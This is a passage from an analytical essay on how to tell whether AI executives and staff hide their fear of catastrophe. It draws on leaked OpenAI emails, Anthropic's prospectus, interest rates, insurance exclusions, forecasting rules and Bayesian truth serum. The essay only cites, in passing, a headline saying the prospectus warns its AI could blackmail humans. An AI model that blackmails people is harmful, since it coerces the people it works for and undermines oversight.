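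The AI equivalent would be a recording of a named executive privately putting the chance of catastrophe at 20% in the same month that he publicly calls it negligible. Nothing like that seems to have become public.

### Emails from OpenAI's early years

The closest thing is the correspondence that came out when Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI". He had concluded that it almost certainly wasn't, so someone other than Google should build it first. This matches the fear he had expressed on his blog three months earlier, which counts against the idea that he was exaggerating in public. But he was trying to interest Musk in a new laboratory, and Musk was already known to be afraid of AI.

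An email from January 2016 is better evidence of a gap between public and private views. OpenAI had launched a month earlier with a promise to encourage its researchers to publish. Ilya Sutskever, its research director, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He worried that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous build the unsafe kind. He also thought openness was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI later published the exchange to show that Musk had agreed to the plan.

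The founders were hiding a reservation about openness, which they held partly because of an attention hazard. Altman and Musk had both already said publicly that AI was dangerous, so that belief wasn't hidden. In 2017 Sutskever, writing for himself and fellow founder Greg Brockman, told Musk that they feared an "AGI dictatorship", including one run by Musk. Someone could have this fear about who controls AI and still think extinction very unlikely.

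The lawyers in this case chose emails relevant to money, control and broken promises, so the absence of frank talk about extinction isn't evidence that nobody talked about it. The emails are also about a decade old, and a researcher would need executives' messages from 2026 to learn whether they hid their fear that year.

Future lawsuits may produce such records. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a prosecutor would have to look into what the company knew. The law could discourage false reassurance, but it might also lead cautious lawyers to advise executives to say nothing.

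### What companies tell investors

A company selling shares in the United States must tell investors about significant risks. If its registration statement leaves one out and investors lose money, they can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. No one can sue them for warning of a disaster that doesn't happen. Companies therefore include dangers their managers consider unlikely and copy other companies' warnings.

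Warnings about AI have spread quickly under these rules. The Conference Board, a business research group, reported in 2025 that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 disclosed at least one material AI risk, up from 12% in 2023. The risk they cited most often was damage to their reputation. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, a 2025 paper by Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, analysed more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the disclosures were generic.

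Such a disclosure is weak evidence of what managers believe. Suppose 30% of companies have managers who are seriously worried about AI, and that 95% of those companies and 70% of the others list it as a risk. Seeing AI on a company's list then raises the probability that its managers are worried only from 30% to about 37%.

Anthropic's prospectus is more interesting because its warnings went much further. The company published it on 26 October 2026, before first selling shares to the public, and warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that no company in modern history had gone to such extremes. The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

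A long list of risks doesn't by itself show that a company is afraid, though. In the same comparison, the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, an expert on share offerings said that sprawling lists are common. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX, which also develops AI models, spent 38 pages on its risks, while Anthropic spent 93. Both companies were subject to the same law, so the law alone can't explain why Anthropic wrote so much more.

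Fear may explain why Anthropic's filing mentions extinction, but the company's lawyers also had a legal reason to include it. Evan Hubinger had given a public warning only weeks earlier, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the company had left the risk out and a disaster had followed, investors could have quoted both men in court. The State of AI, a website, observed in September that talk of existential risk had carried unusually few consequences for Anthropic until it had to put the risk in a signed filing. But omitting the risk would probably have been more dangerous for the company than disclosing it.

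Earlier drafts could help separate these explanations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) reported the wording on 29 September, three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned. Companies that submit drafts to the regulator confidentially must publish them before they start marketing the shares. If a draft from before his resignation contained the same warning, the publicity can't have caused it.

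### Was the prospectus calmer than the company?

Some readers thought Anthropic had understated its concern. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The filing's wording partly supports this complaint. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company wrote that people had raised such concerns "both within our organization" and outside it. An investor could read that sentence without learning that the chief executive is one of those people, or that his estimate of the risk is at least 10%.

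The company also described many dangers in terms of their effect on its business. It warned, for example, that models might improve faster than its safety measures, which could lead to accidents, regulation or a damaged reputation. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticises the company for saying little about the risks to everyone else. But a prospectus is supposed to cover risks to investors, so this emphasis isn't good evidence of concealment.

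Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that cites Politico, says Anthropic listed its public statements about AI safety as a risk to its business. The company feared investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that could affect its staff. A company that expects to be punished for speaking has a motive to hide its concerns, although Anthropic continued to speak publicly.

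On 19 November, the day the shares began trading, Amodei was blunter. He named loss of control as a risk and promised that Anthropic would slow the training and release of its models for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone. Amodei's promise could fit that reading if he meant that he would delay an unsafe model but wouldn't hold back a safe one while rivals carried on. If the promise and the prospectus do conflict, the prospectus is the better guide to what the company will do, because investors can sue over it more easily.

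Someone counting refusals to comment might mistake a company's silence during a share sale for evasion. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to answer a columnist's questions about its prospectus, citing rules that limit what companies may say during the process. OpenAI can't yet serve as a comparison because it submitted its own prospectus confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

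### Share prices and interest rates

Investors bought Anthropic's shares after reading that its product might end humanity. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports a first-day closing price of just over $97. The buyers may still have taken the warning seriously. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at 20% has no reason on that account to prefer the bonds, because the two can pay him different amounts only if he survives.

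Extinction should affect the choice between spending money now and saving it for later. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish use this in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which grew out of an essay they published in 2023. If people expect to die soon, they have less reason to save. If they expect AI to make them much richer, they also have less reason to save, because they won't need the money as much. In both cases lenders would demand a higher interest rate. A standard version of the relationship is

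r = ρ + δ + θg

where r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone getting richer.

If ρ is 1%, g is 2%, θ is 1 and nobody expects extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected AI to raise growth to 10%, the rate would be 11%. Chow and colleagues found that real rates do tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. They concluded from the low long-term rates in 2023 that investors didn't expect AI to bring either catastrophe or explosive growth within the next few decades.

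This test doesn't depend on investors being candid. A fund manager who dismisses the risk of extinction on television can still borrow heavily and spend the money. But the test isn't sensitive enough to detect moderate fear. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, so even if every investor agreed with Hubinger's lower bound, the rate in the example would rise only from 3% to 4%. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily raise it by as much.

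It is even worse at detecting fear among a small elite. If a thousand insiders privately expected catastrophe and each moved $10 million out of US government bonds, the total would be $10 billion, or 0.03% of a market of about $30 trillion. Their trades might matter if others copied them, but otherwise hardly anyone would notice.

Economists can also dispute the signs in the formula. People may save more if they expect AI to take their jobs or think that only owners of capital will do well, and more saving pushes rates down. Since expecting doom and expecting abundance both push rates up, a rise wouldn't show which investors expected. I think the argument is decent evidence that most investors in 2023 weren't expecting a transformation soon, but it's almost no help in telling whether anyone was hiding their fear.

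### What insurers exclude

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a danger, so their contracts may be a guide to what they believe. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude liability for AI from some policies. Berkley's proposed wording covered any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions.

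These exclusions are better evidence of uncertainty than of fear. An insurer can cope with one customer's AI making a $400 million mistake, but it could go bankrupt if a fault in one popular model caused losses for 10,000 customers at once. It also has few past claims to use in calculating a premium. The risk of extinction doesn't explain the exclusions, because insurers would face no claims after it.

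Anthropic warned in the prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The warning implies that such an incident could be enormously expensive, but not that it is likely.

### Savings, careers and safety spending

A few people who fear AI have changed how they save. Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. In the same article, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, expected everything to be automated by the time he could use his retirement savings, if people were still here. As in the interest rate argument, people can stop saving either because they fear a catastrophe or because they hope AI will make savings unnecessary.

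People with lower estimates have less reason to stop saving. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% per decade, someone would have a 73% chance of avoiding it for 30 years. She would still have good reason to save for retirement, so her pension contributions don't show that she is lying about the 10%. Contributions would be stronger evidence of insincerity from someone who publicly claimed to be almost certain of extinction by 2035, though he might be saving out of habit or because his wife wants him to.

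Careers are harder to interpret. Coxon gave up shares when he left, which shows that he was serious, but many people who fear AI go on building it. They usually argue, as Altman did in his email to Musk, that somebody will build it anyway. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company wins the race and 15% if hers does. She could be terrified and still work late to help her company win. If she is wrong that her company is more careful, her work increases the danger, but that doesn't mean her fear is insincere.

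Others accept the risk for the benefits. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei recalled that his father had died of a disease that later became curable. Someone who hopes AI will cure many more diseases might accept a risk that others would find intolerable. High pay and fascinating work are also reasons to stay, and people tend not to mention them when explaining why they work on something dangerous.

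Spending on safety is hard to interpret because companies decide what to call safety. Work that stops a chatbot from insulting customers may come out of the same budget as work on controlling superintelligence, and a company would pay for the first even if it saw no danger in AI. Specific promises are easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured so far for work on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. In May 2024 it broke up the team responsible, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI may have exaggerated its concern in 2023, or its leaders may have meant the promise and then found that they needed the chips for paying customers.

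The most informative spending would be on something that reduces the risk of catastrophe, doesn't improve the product and gets no publicity. Outsiders rarely see such spending, but auditors with access to a company's accounts could.

### Rewarding forecasts

Researchers can also pay people for honest answers. Forecasting tournaments usually do this with a scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who assigns probability p to an event gets a penalty of (p − 1)² if it happens and p² if it doesn't.

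Suppose a researcher believes there is a 10% chance that an AI-run cyberattack will cause over $10 billion of damage next year. Her expected penalty is lowest if she truthfully says 10%, which gives 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.090. Saying 1% to sound calm gives 0.098, and saying 30% to sound alarmed gives 0.130.

The rule fails for extinction because the forecaster can only be scored if humanity survives, and the penalty in that case, p², is smallest when p is zero. The rule therefore rewards her for saying that extinction is impossible, whatever she believes, and a tournament that used it would lead forecasters to hide their concern.

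Paying the pessimist first is one way round this. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at a real rate of 2%, the bet was worth taking only if he thought the chance of doom by then was above about 35%. But with so little money at stake, either man could have taken the bet for the publicity. A larger bet would require the other side to trust the pessimist not to spend the money before 2030.

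Another way is to score people on how well they predict each other's answers. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded forecasters partly for predicting what other groups in the tournament would say. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts on the subject and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions. These predictions about other people's answers can be scored straight away, but if everyone wrongly thinks their colleagues are calm, the method rewards people for predicting answers that reflect that mistake.

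### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a method that pays people for their own views without waiting to see who is right. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(share who gave it / geometric mean of the shares people predicted)

so people do well when their answer is more common than the group expected. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

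Honesty pays because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose employees of an AI company know that either 60% or 20% of them privately consider extinction a serious risk, and that the two are equally likely. A worried employee is more likely to come from a worried company, so she expects 50% to share her view. An unworried one expects 33%. If everyone else is honest, their average scores are:

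| Private view | Answers "serious risk" | Answers "not serious" |
|---|---|---|
| Serious risk | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| Not serious | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Each does better by telling the truth, and the researchers can pay them the same week.

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method on more than 2,000 psychologists in a study published in 2012. They asked about bad research practices and told some of the psychologists that more truthful answers would lead to larger donations to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. The researchers could not check the answers, but people have little reason to confess falsely to fraud.

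The method's main weakness for AI staff is that it assumes most people already answer honestly. If everyone predicts that 25% will answer "serious risk" but only 10% do, because the rest are hiding their concern, that answer scores −0.92 and "not serious" scores +0.18, so the method would pay people to keep hiding their concern. The payments are also small, and fifty dollars won't persuade an employee to risk her job if she fears that her employer will identify her.
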